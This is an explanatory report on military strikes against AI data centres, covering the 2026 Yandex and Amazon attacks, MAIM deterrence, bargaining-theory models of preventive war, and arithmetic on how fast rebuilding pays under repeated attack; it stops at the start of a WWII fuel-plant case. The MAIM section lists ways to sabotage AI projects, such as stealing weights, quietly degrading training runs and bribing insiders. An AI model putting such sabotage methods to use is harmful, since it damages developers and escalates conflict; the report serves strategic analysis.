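# Rebuilding a struck AI cluster under the threat of repeated strikes

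## What a strike on an AI cluster destroys and what survives it

An AI cluster is a site, or a group of linked sites, where many thousands of specialised chips work together to train large AI models (the long computation that produces a model) or run them (using the finished model to answer requests). Engineers call the chips accelerators, the best-known kind being the graphics processor, or GPU, and they call the chips' capacity for AI computation "compute". The largest clusters are among the most expensive things people build. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site will cost $32 billion, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. It will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields.

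If an enemy destroys an AI cluster, its owner has to decide whether to rebuild, how fast and where, knowing that the attacker may strike again. Data centres have already come under attack in wars. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company, and then one belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers for training AI models, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

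These were not frontier training clusters, the few very large ones on which the leading companies train their most capable AI models. Yandex's machines use the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and the best of them ranks 101st among the world's supercomputers. The company's Kaluga site has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, while the biggest sites that Epoch AI tracks exceed 1,000. As of early December 2026, no public report describes the bombing of a frontier training cluster, so the effects of such an attack have to be inferred from smaller data centres, other industrial targets and modelling.

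### The parts of a cluster

Electricity reaches a cluster through a substation or from turbines on the site, with diesel generators in reserve. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so chillers and fans take up much of the grounds. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the power the computing equipment uses. Inside the building, the accelerators sit in racks. A fast network connects them because, during training, each accelerator works on part of a single calculation and must keep exchanging results with the others. Storage machines hold the training data and copies of the model.

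An attacker can shut down a cluster without hitting its chips. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) pointed to the exposed cooling units, generators and gas turbines around the halls, and cited Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that losing some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. A site that loses only its chillers still has its accelerators, and replacing industrial equipment is a smaller problem than replacing tens of thousands of very scarce chips.

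Whether the accelerators survive depends heavily on fire, smoke and water. Many Yandex halls draw in outside air to cool the racks. According to specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), this design lets soot from a fire elsewhere in the building pass through the filters and settle on the circuit boards. The carbon particles conduct electricity and short-circuit closely spaced contacts, and combustion products later corrode the metal. The specialists think liquid cooling gives better protection. In the Gulf, fire suppression added water damage to the damage done by drones.

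All four specialists were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Eleven days later, the company said that its three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to new sites, as reported in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The specialists had reasoned from the cooling design. Yandex could inspect the machines directly, but it also had customers and investors to reassure. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the machines were not yet back in service. Only their return to service would settle whether they had been damaged.

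If the chips survive, the owner only has to move them and do some construction, but if they burn, the owner has to buy new ones. For Russia, buying chips is the hardest part of rebuilding, because Western sanctions force buyers to import advanced chips through indirect routes at high cost.

### What survives elsewhere

The most valuable thing in a cluster may be information, which is easy to copy. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which make up the finished model. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on one large disk. To resume an interrupted training run, engineers need a checkpoint, a saved training state that contains the weights and the training software's working records. A checkpoint is usually several times larger than the weights alone, but it is still small by data-centre standards, and the code is smaller still.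 An owner who sends a checkpoint to another site every six hours loses roughly six hours of computation if the building burns.

Backups also limited the loss of ordinary cloud data in the same strikes. Yandex recovered 97.16% of its customers' data and lost the other 2.84%, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Only customers without backups on the platform lost data. Meduza estimated that the lost data could total about 100,000 terabytes, or fifty thousand times the size of the trillion-weight model above. Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the Gulf sites, but most customers resumed work from copies in other regions. Storing copies abroad helps too. Ukraine kept critical data on servers in allied countries, while Russian law requires storage at home, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'This effectively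 sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so an AI developer that fears espionage more than bombing might keep very few. But keeping a second copy at another well-guarded site costs little compared with the training run that produced the weights, so it seems unlikely that a frontier developer would go without one.

Staff and contracts mostly survive as well. Researchers can work far from the halls where their models train, and a chip order remains valid after the building it was meant for is destroyed. But the agreements for grid connection and water supply, like the building permits, are tied to the site. They keep their value only if the owner rebuilds there, at a location the attacker already knows.

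The owner may also have compute elsewhere, or be able to rent it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American sites together held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide as of late 2025, an average of a little over 1% per site. Losing one would hurt its owner badly but barely reduce the world's supply. The owner can't easily rent a very large number of accelerators on a single fast network, though, so a strike would set back the biggest training runs more than smaller experiments or the serving of existing models.

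### The order of rebuilding

Rebuilding runs through roughly these steps:

1. Crews put out the fires, clear the wreckage and test what is left. Boards that look intact may carry soot or water damage, so technicians have to check them before switching them on.
2. The owner chooses between the old site, a new one and several smaller ones.
3. Builders restore or construct the power connection, the halls and the cooling.
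4. The owner finds accelerators by salvaging the old ones, taking some from other sites or ordering new ones.
5. Technicians install the racks, connect the network and test the whole system, since one faulty link can hold up a run across thousands of chips.
6. Engineers copy in the data, load the last checkpoint and resume training.

Some of these steps overlap, since a sensible owner orders chips and electrical equipment in the first week, before clearing the site. The rebuild time, R, is the number of months from the strike until equivalent capacity is working again. The slowest chain of steps determines R. Suppose power and cooling take eight months, new chips take five, and installation takes two months once both are ready. Then R is ten months, and getting the chips sooner would not shorten it.

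Estimates of Yandex's recovery time differ widely. Experts consulted by the newspaper Kommersant expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months, Meduza reported, while most of the experts Fortune cited said months, if not years. Part of the capacity can return much earlier than the rest, because data centres normally come online in stages, as Epoch AI has observed from satellite images. Moving surviving hardware can also speed up recovery. Yandex moved its supercomputers out of their old locations within 18 days of the first strike. The move was easier because they were, according to a source cited by Forbes Russia, three independent machines and did not have to stay together. A frontier cluster would be much harder to move, because it works as one machine and needs a power supply large enough for all of it.

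### Why a state would strike

The simplest motive for striking a data centre is that armed forces use it. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon's cloud carries some American military workloads, though Kahn found no confirmation that the strikes had affected them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition over AI, expects more such strikes as armed forces come to depend on AI, and compares the data centres they rely on to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

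Retaliation and economic pressure are also motives. Ukraine says it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites, and the Yandex strikes disrupted payments, taxis and court hearings across Russia.

A preventive strike, by contrast, aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The attack on Sberbank's site at Balakovo comes closest among the cases so far. Russian state media reported in 2024 that the site would host the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start work in 2027, and Reuters described the series of attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. But Ukraine's stated reason was retaliation, and Russia is not near the frontier of AI. An attacker that fears the finished capability has a reason to strike again for as long as the rival keeps working towards it, whereas one that is retaliating may stop when the fighting does.

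### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case for expecting preventive attacks on AI projects. It was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a state that built superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Because either outcome threatens rivals' survival, they expect rivals to disable the project before it gets that far. Each government can work this out in advance, so the expectation of sabotage should keep it from making the attempt. They think the great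 powers are already in this position and need no treaty to bring it about.

The ladder of escalation described by Hendrycks and his co-authors has five rungs. The first is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which thieves steal the weights, or hackers quietly degrade a training run or make GPUs fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. The fifth is broader hostilities, with large attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because the lower rungs should be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the AI race, warns that deterrence resting on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable.

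The paper's argument depends on the "relative ease" of sabotage. It lists many ways in, from bribed or blackmailed insiders to flaws in office software, and claims that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as a normal build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to insiders, hackers and sabotage during construction.

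All of this is about how easy it is to disable a project once. The deterrence chapter does not discuss what the target does next, and the weights, code and staff will usually survive. Suppose missiles destroy a cluster four months before a training run would finish. If the owner has a recent checkpoint elsewhere and needs nine months to rebuild, the run finishes thirteen months after the strike instead of four. The attacker has gained nine months, which is the rebuild time R, and may have started a war. An open cyberattack that leaves the chips intact would probably cause a shorter delay, while covert sabotage could cause a longer one if the victim continues a corrupted run for months before noticing.

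The delay from a strike could help the attacker, who might use it to catch up or to negotiate, and the prospect of losing a $32 billion site could deter a government from starting the project. But *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the stronger claim that rivals will stop the project before it is completed. If the target is determined to rebuild, one strike only postpones completion. To prevent completion, the attacker has to be able and willing to strike again, or the target has to believe that it would.

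The case for MAIM and the owner's decision after a strike both depend on whether visible rebuilding would provoke another attack. An attacker who sees construction crews and new cooling equipment can tell that the effect of the first strike is wearing off, but a second strike has its own drawbacks and risks. A shorter rebuilding time, R, brings the cluster back sooner, but it may also just expose the next set of accelerators to the same missiles.

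An owner who expects another strike can use hardening, concealment or dispersal. Hardening makes a site more difficult to destroy, for example with concrete, burial or air defence. Concealment makes the site or its purpose harder to detect. Dispersal spreads capacity over several sites so that no single strike destroys most of it. Yandex's new locations are "more secure", according to The Moscow Times' account of the company's statement, but the account doesn't specify which of these methods, if any, the company chose.

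## How an attacker notices rebuilding and decides whether to strike again

A government that has bombed an AI cluster has to find out what it destroyed, watch for repairs and judge what the owner wants the repaired cluster for. Then it has to decide whether another attack is worthwhile, and when to launch it. It will know less than the owner at every step, and some of its errors could lead it to bomb a site it would otherwise have left alone.

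### Assessing the damage

Satellite and drone pictures show collapsed roofs, burnt walls and wrecked cooling units, but not whether the accelerators still work, and the rebuild time depends heavily on that. In the Yandex case, anyone relying on public sources had to choose between the outside specialists' account and the company's, though Ukrainian planners may have had better information.

Customers of a cloud company notice when its services fail, so outages give outsiders a rough idea of the damage. A cluster that only trains models has no such customers, so it could stay offline for months or come back early and few people outside the company would know.

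An attacker has little reason to believe the owner's account of the damage, even if it is true, because the owner wants investors to think the damage is light and the attacker to think it is heavy. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) identifies private information that each side can gain by misrepresenting as one of two main reasons rational states fight even though war harms both. An attacker that disbelieves a true report of heavy damage may waste a strike on machines that already don't work, while one that believes a false report gives the owner months to rebuild undisturbed.

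### Watching for repair

Large data centres are easy to spot during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages that analysts can follow from above. Crews clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and walls. Cooling equipment and substations follow. The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test the site and bring it into service.

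Researchers recognise an AI data centre mainly by its supporting equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can use, and it thinks these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Building permits and air-quality permits often supply the remaining details.

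Images can also show that owners' statements are wrong. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a large training cluster owned by the AI company xAI, which had permits for 15.

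All this gives a watcher plenty of notice of a new site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the projects Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. A repair could give much less notice because the land is already clear, and the foundations and grid connection may have survived. The first visible change might be a new roof or a row of new chillers. The work that experts expected to take Yandex about six months would involve few of the stages that analysts normally follow.

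Imagery shows much less once the roof is on. The Federation of American Scientists finds it better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished site changes little and parked vehicles only show that staff are probably there. Deliveries are also hard to interpret, because a lorry carrying accelerators looks much like one carrying office furniture. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers this from who bought which chips, assuming that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. It sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running.

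The public record also has large gaps. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Governments also have better satellites, informants and intercepted messages, so the public record is a lower limit on what an attacker could know. Civilians using commercial satellite images can already follow the rebuilding of a large cluster, and an owner should assume that a hostile state can too.

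### Judging its purpose

An attacker that only wants to punish the owner or disrupt its economy doesn't need to know what the rebuilt cluster is for. An attacker that wants to prevent the training of a model it fears does need to know, because the same accelerators can train that model or serve a chatbot to the public. Cooling units hint at the cluster's size but not its use. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies under secret arrangements.

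An attacker may also not know who decided to rebuild. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that many independent private companies make key decisions about AI development in the United States. A company might rebuild because it has customers and an insurance payment, not because of a national plan. But the paper also predicts that the US government will take a more active role if China begins attacking AI projects. After a first strike, a foreign government would therefore have somewhat better grounds for treating a company's rebuilding as state policy.

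Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres as one way to keep deterrence stable. Inspection could help an owner whose aims are harmless, but it would do little for one that is rebuilding to finish the project that provoked the strike.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than any of these observations. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller considers attacks on projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than humans and can improve itself. He argues that decision-makers' expectations about AGI affect stability more than the actual rate of progress does. He also points out that China's leaders might prefer to let the United States build AGI first, then copy the results and put them to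 better use. In that case, spying on a cluster would serve them better than bombing it.

### The commitment problem

If the attacker sees the rebuilding clearly and understands its purpose, the two sides could still, in principle, make a deal. The owner could promise never to use the rebuilt cluster to dominate its rival, and both would avoid another attack. The second of Fearon's two reasons for war explains why such a deal can fail. No court or police force stands above states to enforce it, and once the owner is stronger, it will have the means and the incentive to demand more. Even if the weaker state never expects an invasion, it attacks because it fears the terms it would later have to accept.

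Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the "bargaining surplus", which is the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could each secure by fighting. In a simple case, where both sides care a lot about the future, the declining state attacks if

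Δ(1 − k) > k

Here Δ is the fall in its chance of winning a war, and k is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. Suppose a state would win 60% of the time today but 30% after its rival's cluster is working, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the prize. If the state waits, it has to give the rival what the rival could then get by fighting, which is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. That leaves the state with 44%, so it attacks. If its chance of winning would fall only to 40%, waiting leaves it with 52%, so it keeps the peace.

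Rebuilding restores Δ, the owner's expected gain in power, which the first strike took away. Each month of construction brings that gain closer, so a promise that the attacker didn't trust before the strike is no easier to trust after it. The speed of rebuilding also matters, because Powell's condition concerns the size of the shift in each period. Slow rebuilding gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain in small steps, while a cluster that returns within a few months may bring the whole shift at once.

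In these models, Fearon and Powell assume that winning a war settles the dispute for good, but a strike on an AI cluster only delays the owner. A strike is therefore worth less to the attacker than a victory is in the models, and when the owner rebuilds, the attacker has to decide again whether to strike.

Fearon mentions two ways that a rising state and a declining one can avoid war. The rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they allowed their rivals compensating gains in territory. For AI this might mean sharing the technology, an inducement Mueller discusses. The declining state could also commit itself to fight later, when the rival makes its demands, so that it need not fight now. An attacker that could credibly threaten to destroy the finished cluster as soon as the owner misused it could leave the construction site alone.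 But by then the owner may be too strong to attack, or may have copied the dangerous model elsewhere.

The predicted response depends on whether the owner rebuilds openly or in secret. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) starts from the fact that most large shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. If rivals can see an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the investment could escape detection, the state may be tempted to complete it before rivals can respond. Rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The theory therefore doesn't imply that visible rebuilding causes the second strike. A government that rebuilds openly has presumably concluded, perhaps wrongly, that its rival won't attack or that the risk is acceptable.

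Analysts disagree about how likely the commitment problem is to lead to war over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it contributes to a significant risk of war as one state nears superintelligence. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, considers the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If that's right, the state with the most reason to bomb a rebuilt cluster may be the leader in AI, and the cluster's owner may be a rival trying to catch up.

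### When another strike is worth it

An attacker that behaves rationally strikes again when the harm it expects to avert exceeds the cost of attacking, including retaliation. As a formula, it strikes if

q × m × h > C

where q is the chance that the strike succeeds, m is the number of months of delay it would cause, h is the harm averted by each month of delay, and C is the total cost of the attack.

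A hypothetical attacker expects an 80% chance of success and a delay of ten months, and values each month of delay at $2 billion. The strike is therefore worth an expected $16 billion to it, so it attacks if the weapons, losses and diplomatic damage come to $5 billion. If there is also an even chance that the owner retaliates by destroying a $30 billion data centre on the attacker's side, the expected cost rises to $20 billion, which is more than the strike is worth.

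The first strike changes these numbers in both directions. The attacker has tested its methods and seen how the owner responds, but the owner has had time to add air defences and may feel more pressure to retaliate. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that protecting a target reduces q but deters an attacker only if attacking costs something. If a cyberattack costs almost nothing, a state has little reason to stop trying, even if its chance of success is tiny.

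The length of the delay, m, is probably the easiest number to get wrong. The political scientist Dan Reiter studied preventive attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and found that they generally failed to delay the spread of such weapons. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* suggests that physical attacks on AI would delay it by roughly one to five years. A government that expects a five-year delay will attack in cases where one that accepts Reiter's finding would hold back.

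Even if an attack passes this test, the attacker has to weigh it against attacking later. Waiting gives the attacker time to negotiate and to learn more about the cluster's purpose, and it has little downside as long as the site can't yet compute anything. Waiting becomes dangerous if the owner is about to finish rebuilding, or is building defences that will soon make a strike much harder.

### Choosing the moment

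Most of a cluster's value is installed late in its construction. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Land, buildings, and power and cooling systems account for $12 billion of this, and servers and the network for the other $26 billion, or 68%. Servers contain ordinary processors, memory and other parts as well as accelerators. *Why Nvidia Is Worth $5 Trillion* (Techflie, 2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that GPUs alone take roughly 39% of total spending. At that share, a one-gigawatt cluster with Epoch AI's total cost would contain about $15 billion of accelerators.

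In a hypothetical case, an owner rebuilds such a cluster from the ground up in 18 months, spending the $12 billion evenly over that time and finishing four equal halls in months 9, 12, 15 and 18. Each hall will hold $6.5 billion of servers and network equipment, including about $3.7 billion of accelerators. The owner can fill each hall as soon as it is ready, or store all the servers elsewhere and install them in month 18. For simplicity, installation takes no time and a strike destroys everything on the site.

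| Month of the strike | Loss if the owner fills halls as they finish | Computing already done | Loss if the owner installs all servers in month 18 | Computing already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $4 billion | none | $4 billion | none |
| 14 | $22 billion | 1.75 months | $9 billion | none |
| 19 | $38 billion | 5.5 months | $38 billion | 1 month |

("Computing already done" is in months of work by the full cluster.)

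A strike in month 6 destroys some concrete and steel and sets the owner back by about six months. By month 19 the attacker can destroy everything, including accelerators that may be very hard to replace, but the cluster has been running and the owner could already have copied the results to another site. The attacker would most like to strike when the servers are installed but have done little work. Satellite pictures are least useful then, because the roof has been on for months and the remaining changes are indoors.

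Installing the servers last takes away the attacker's best opportunity during construction. A strike in month 14 would destroy $13 billion less equipment, and the attacker may not know whether the halls are empty. But waiting until month 18 leaves hardware idle, losing nine months of work from the first hall, six from the second and three from the third, equal to 4.5 months of work by the whole cluster. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* implies that owning servers and network equipment costs about 24% of their price per year, so leaving them unused for that long costs about $2.3 billion. On these numbers, installing last is worth it if the owner thinks the chance of a strike around month 14 is above about 18%. If the owner can't buy replacements at any normal price, it is worth it at a lower probability.

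But if the attacker waits until month 19, an owner who installs late loses just as much as one who installs early, and gets 4.5 months less computing before the strike. So late installation suits an owner who expects an attack during construction. An owner in a hurry to complete a training run may prefer to fill the first hall immediately and accept the risk.

### Whether rebuilding causes the attack

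People who warn that rebuilding invites a second strike may mean that it reveals a target, that it signals the owner's intentions, or that it causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

Construction at a new site can reveal a location that the attacker didn't know. At the old site, the attacker already knows the location and learns from construction only that there is again something worth striking. Records of when and how an attacker first identified each site would show how much visible construction helped.

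Rebuilding is evidence of intent only if an owner with harmless aims would have acted differently. Most companies would want to replace a profitable data centre, so replacing one is weak evidence of a plan for dominance. A government that diverts scarce chips from paying customers to restore a single training cluster gives stronger evidence. The best evidence that attackers infer intent from rebuilding would be minutes or memoirs showing that their leaders changed their view of the owner because it rebuilt. Their choice of targets would also be evidence if they had equal access to several rebuilt sites, hit the ones connected to the capability they feared and spared the commercial ones.

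The claim that rebuilding causes further attacks is the one that should affect the owner's decision, and it is the hardest to test. Attackers rarely bomb rubble, so a second attack on the same site nearly always follows some rebuilding. But an attacker that finds nothing to hit there may hit another of the owner's data centres instead. The useful comparison is between the total number of attacks the owner would suffer if it rebuilt and the total if it put the same accelerators somewhere else or did without them.

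No one can observe what would have happened if the same owner had not rebuilt, but similar cases give a rough idea. If owners that rebuild are struck no more often than owners in the same war that don't, rebuilding probably isn't causing the attacks. Strikes clustered soon after new roofs or cooling equipment appear would suggest that the attacker is reacting to repairs, while strikes that follow the course of the wider war would suggest another cause. The distinction matters for cases like Taleghan 2, an Iranian site that Israel bombed in 2024 and Iran then rebuilt.

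The comparison must include sites that stay untouched after repair, which are easy to miss because they rarely make news. Owners are more likely to rebuild where they expect to be left alone, as Debs and Monteiro's argument would predict, so a low rate of second strikes among rebuilt sites could hide a real danger to the others. If owners repair their most valuable sites first, the rate is instead biased upward, because an attacker would want to hit those sites anyway.

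Some sites may also escape attack because the attacker can't destroy them. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports that satellite images of Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's underground nuclear facility, show more construction in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. If no attack follows, the rock overhead could be the reason, so the site's survival would be weak evidence that an attacker would spare an ordinary data centre.

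## What fast replacement is worth when the replacement can be hit

An owner can't know whether rebuilding will bring another attack, but it can calculate what a faster rebuild would gain under different assumptions about the attacker. The strike rates and values used here are illustrative. The closest thing to a test of this arithmetic is the Allied bombing of German synthetic fuel plants in 1944 and 1945, when repair crews and bombers worked against each other for almost a year.

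### Strikes at random

The simplest attacker hits a working site at unpredictable times, on average λ times per month of operation, and ignores the construction work. After each hit the owner takes R months to restore full capacity. The site therefore works for 1/λ months on average, stands idle for R months, and then starts the cycle again. The share of all time during which it works is

(1/λ) ÷ (1/λ + R) = 1/(1 + λR)

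With one strike per 12 operating months and a rebuild time of 12 months, the site works half the time. Here is what the owner gains by cutting the rebuild time from 12 months to 6:

| Strike rate | Share of time working, R = 12 | Share of time working, R = 6 | Extra working months per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 60 operating months | 83% | 91% | 0.9 |
| One per 12 operating months | 50% | 67% | 2.0 |
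| One per 2 operating months | 14% | 25% | 1.3 |

Faster rebuilding adds little when strikes are rare, because the site is working most of the time anyway, or when they are very frequent, because the owner soon loses the site again. A small cut in the rebuilding time R adds the most percentage points to the share of time the site works when λR equals 1, which means the site works for as long between strikes as it takes to rebuild. Cutting R from 12 months to 6 helps most at about one strike per 8.5 operating months, where that share rises from 41% to 59%.

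The proportional gain, however, keeps growing with the strike rate. At one strike per 60 operating months, the faster owner gets 9% more computing than the slower one, and at one per 2 months it gets 75% more. An owner whose rival is in the same position might care more about this ratio than about percentage points.

All of this assumes that λ stays the same when the owner replaces the site faster. If a rapid recovery alarms the attacker into striking twice as often, halving R leaves λR unchanged and the site works no more than before. The owner also has to replace it twice as often for each month of work.

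### An attacker that watches the site

An attacker with satellites doesn't have to strike at random. It can let the owner finish, wait until the site has run for D months, and then destroy it. The site works for D months out of every R + D, so its operating share is

D/(R + D)

If the attacker strikes one month after each restart, the cluster operates 7.7% of the time with a rebuild time, R, of 12 months and 14.3% with 6. If the attacker waits six months, the share is 33% even with a 12-month rebuild. Doubling the operating window, D, raises the share as much as halving R, but only doubling D also doubles the work done by each set of hardware. An owner facing this attacker should therefore seriously consider anything that delays the next strike, including air defence and diplomacy, before paying for faster construction.

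If the attacker always strikes just before the restart, D and the share are both zero, whatever the rebuild time. Rebuilding faster then only makes the owner lose equipment more often.

But an attacker may not be able to time its strikes that well. Suppose it needs eight months after each strike to notice the repairs, decide what to do and prepare the next attack. An owner that takes 12 months to rebuild never gets the site working, and cutting that to 9 months doesn't help. Cutting it to 6 gives the owner two working months out of every eight, or 25%.

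The owner may also be able to use part of the site before the rest is ready. If capacity returns steadily over R months and the attacker destroys it all every G months, where G is no longer than R, average capacity is G/(2R) of the full cluster. With a strike every six months, the average is 25% for a 12-month rebuild and 50% for a 6-month rebuild, although the 12-month rebuild is never completed. Building in stages therefore makes speed valuable against an attacker that would otherwise make it worthless, provided the owner has useful work for a quarter or half of a cluster.

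The attacker might instead hit the construction site at random, μ times a month on average. The chance of finishing without an attack is

e^(−μR)

where e is about 2.718. At one attack per ten months (μ = 0.1), the chance is 30% if the work takes 12 months and 55% if it takes 6. If every attack forces the owner to start again, the average time until the site is finished is (e^(μR) − 1)/μ, or 23 months for the slow builder and 8 for the fast one. Halving the rebuild time cuts the average wait by almost two-thirds, because a shorter project is exposed for less time and each failure wastes less work.

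Faster rebuilding helps most when the attacker also strikes construction. If the attacker strikes the operating cluster once per 12 operating months, faster rebuilding raises the share of time the cluster operates from 34% to 59%, compared with 50% to 67% when the attacker spares construction. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a bomb that lands in the second month destroys some foundations but doesn't force the owner to start over.

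### What each working month costs

If each rebuild costs C and the site then works for 1/λ months on average, every operating month costs the owner

C × λ

in replacements. The rebuild time doesn't appear in this formula. An owner that rebuilds faster pays for more replacements per year, but it gets more working months in the same proportion.

Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. If each strike destroys everything, replacement costs $0.6 billion per operating month at one strike per 60 operating months, $3.2 billion at one per 12, and $19 billion at one per 2. In peacetime, owning the servers and network of such a site costs about $0.5 billion a month, on Epoch AI's numbers. If the servers survive and the owner has to replace only the $12 billion of buildings, power and cooling, the cost at one strike per 12 operating months falls to about $1 billion per operating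 month. If an attacker strikes D months after each restart and each rebuild costs C, replacement costs C/D per operating month, which is $38 billion if everything is destroyed and D is 1.

If a working month is worth v to the owner, its average net gain per calendar month is

(v − λC)/(1 + λR)

Rebuilding faster increases the owner's monthly gain if a cluster produces more value between strikes than it costs to replace, and otherwise increases the monthly loss. With one strike per 12 operating months, an owner that values a working month at $5 billion gains about $0.9 billion per calendar month if it rebuilds in 12 months and $1.2 billion if it rebuilds in 6. An owner that values a working month at $2 billion loses $0.6 billion per calendar month with the 12-month rebuild and $0.8 billion with the 6-month one. That owner should stop rebuilding, or wait until strikes become less likely.

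Rebuilding faster usually costs more because of overtime and premiums to suppliers. The $5 billion owner could pay about $5.5 billion (14%) more per rebuild before the faster schedule stopped being worthwhile.

Some owners will run out of accelerators before they run out of money. An owner that can obtain only three more sets, and expects one strike for every 12 months of operation, will get about 36 months of work from them however quickly it installs each one. Installing them faster only brings that work forward, though that may matter a great deal in a race.

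### Finishing a training run

The operating share is a good measure for a site that serves a finished model, because customers need answers every day. A training run needs T months of work, after which the owner can copy the weights to places the attacker can't reach. If strikes come at random at rate λ, the chance that the run finishes without interruption is e^(−λT). The rebuild time doesn't affect this chance, but it matters a lot once a strike has interrupted the run.

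An owner with no saved training state has to begin again after each strike. On average the run then takes (e^(λT) − 1) × (1/λ + R) months. An owner that keeps recent checkpoints elsewhere loses almost no computation, and needs only T × (1 + λR) months. For a run that needs four months of work, the averages are:

| Strike rate | Chance of no interruption | Without saved states, R = 12 | Without saved states, R = 6 | With saved states, R = 12 | With saved states, R = 6 |
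|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 60 operating months | 94% | 5.0 months | 4.5 months | 4.8 months | 4.4 months |
| One per 12 operating months | 72% | 9.5 months | 7.1 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| One per 2 operating months | 14% | 89 months | 51 months | 28 months | 16 months |

At one strike per 12 operating months, speed saves more time than checkpoints do. At one per 2, checkpoints save far more.

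Checkpoints matter even more if the attacker strikes one month after each restart. Without them, a four-month run never finishes, even if each rebuild takes only a week. With them, the run finishes after four months of operation, which is 40 months after it began if each rebuild takes 12 months, or 22 months if each takes 6. Both figures assume the owner has only one site. A country with many clusters could resume the run at another one, so its delay would depend on how much compute it had left.

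### Leuna under repeated attack

Germany had little crude oil and made much of its fuel from coal. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which inspected the plants and collected their records as the war ended, reported that 13 synthetic fuel plants supplied nearly all of the country's aviation fuel and three newer ones supplied a little more. The Allies began bombing these plants on 12 May 1944. Over the following year they made 651 attacks on German oil targets, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*.

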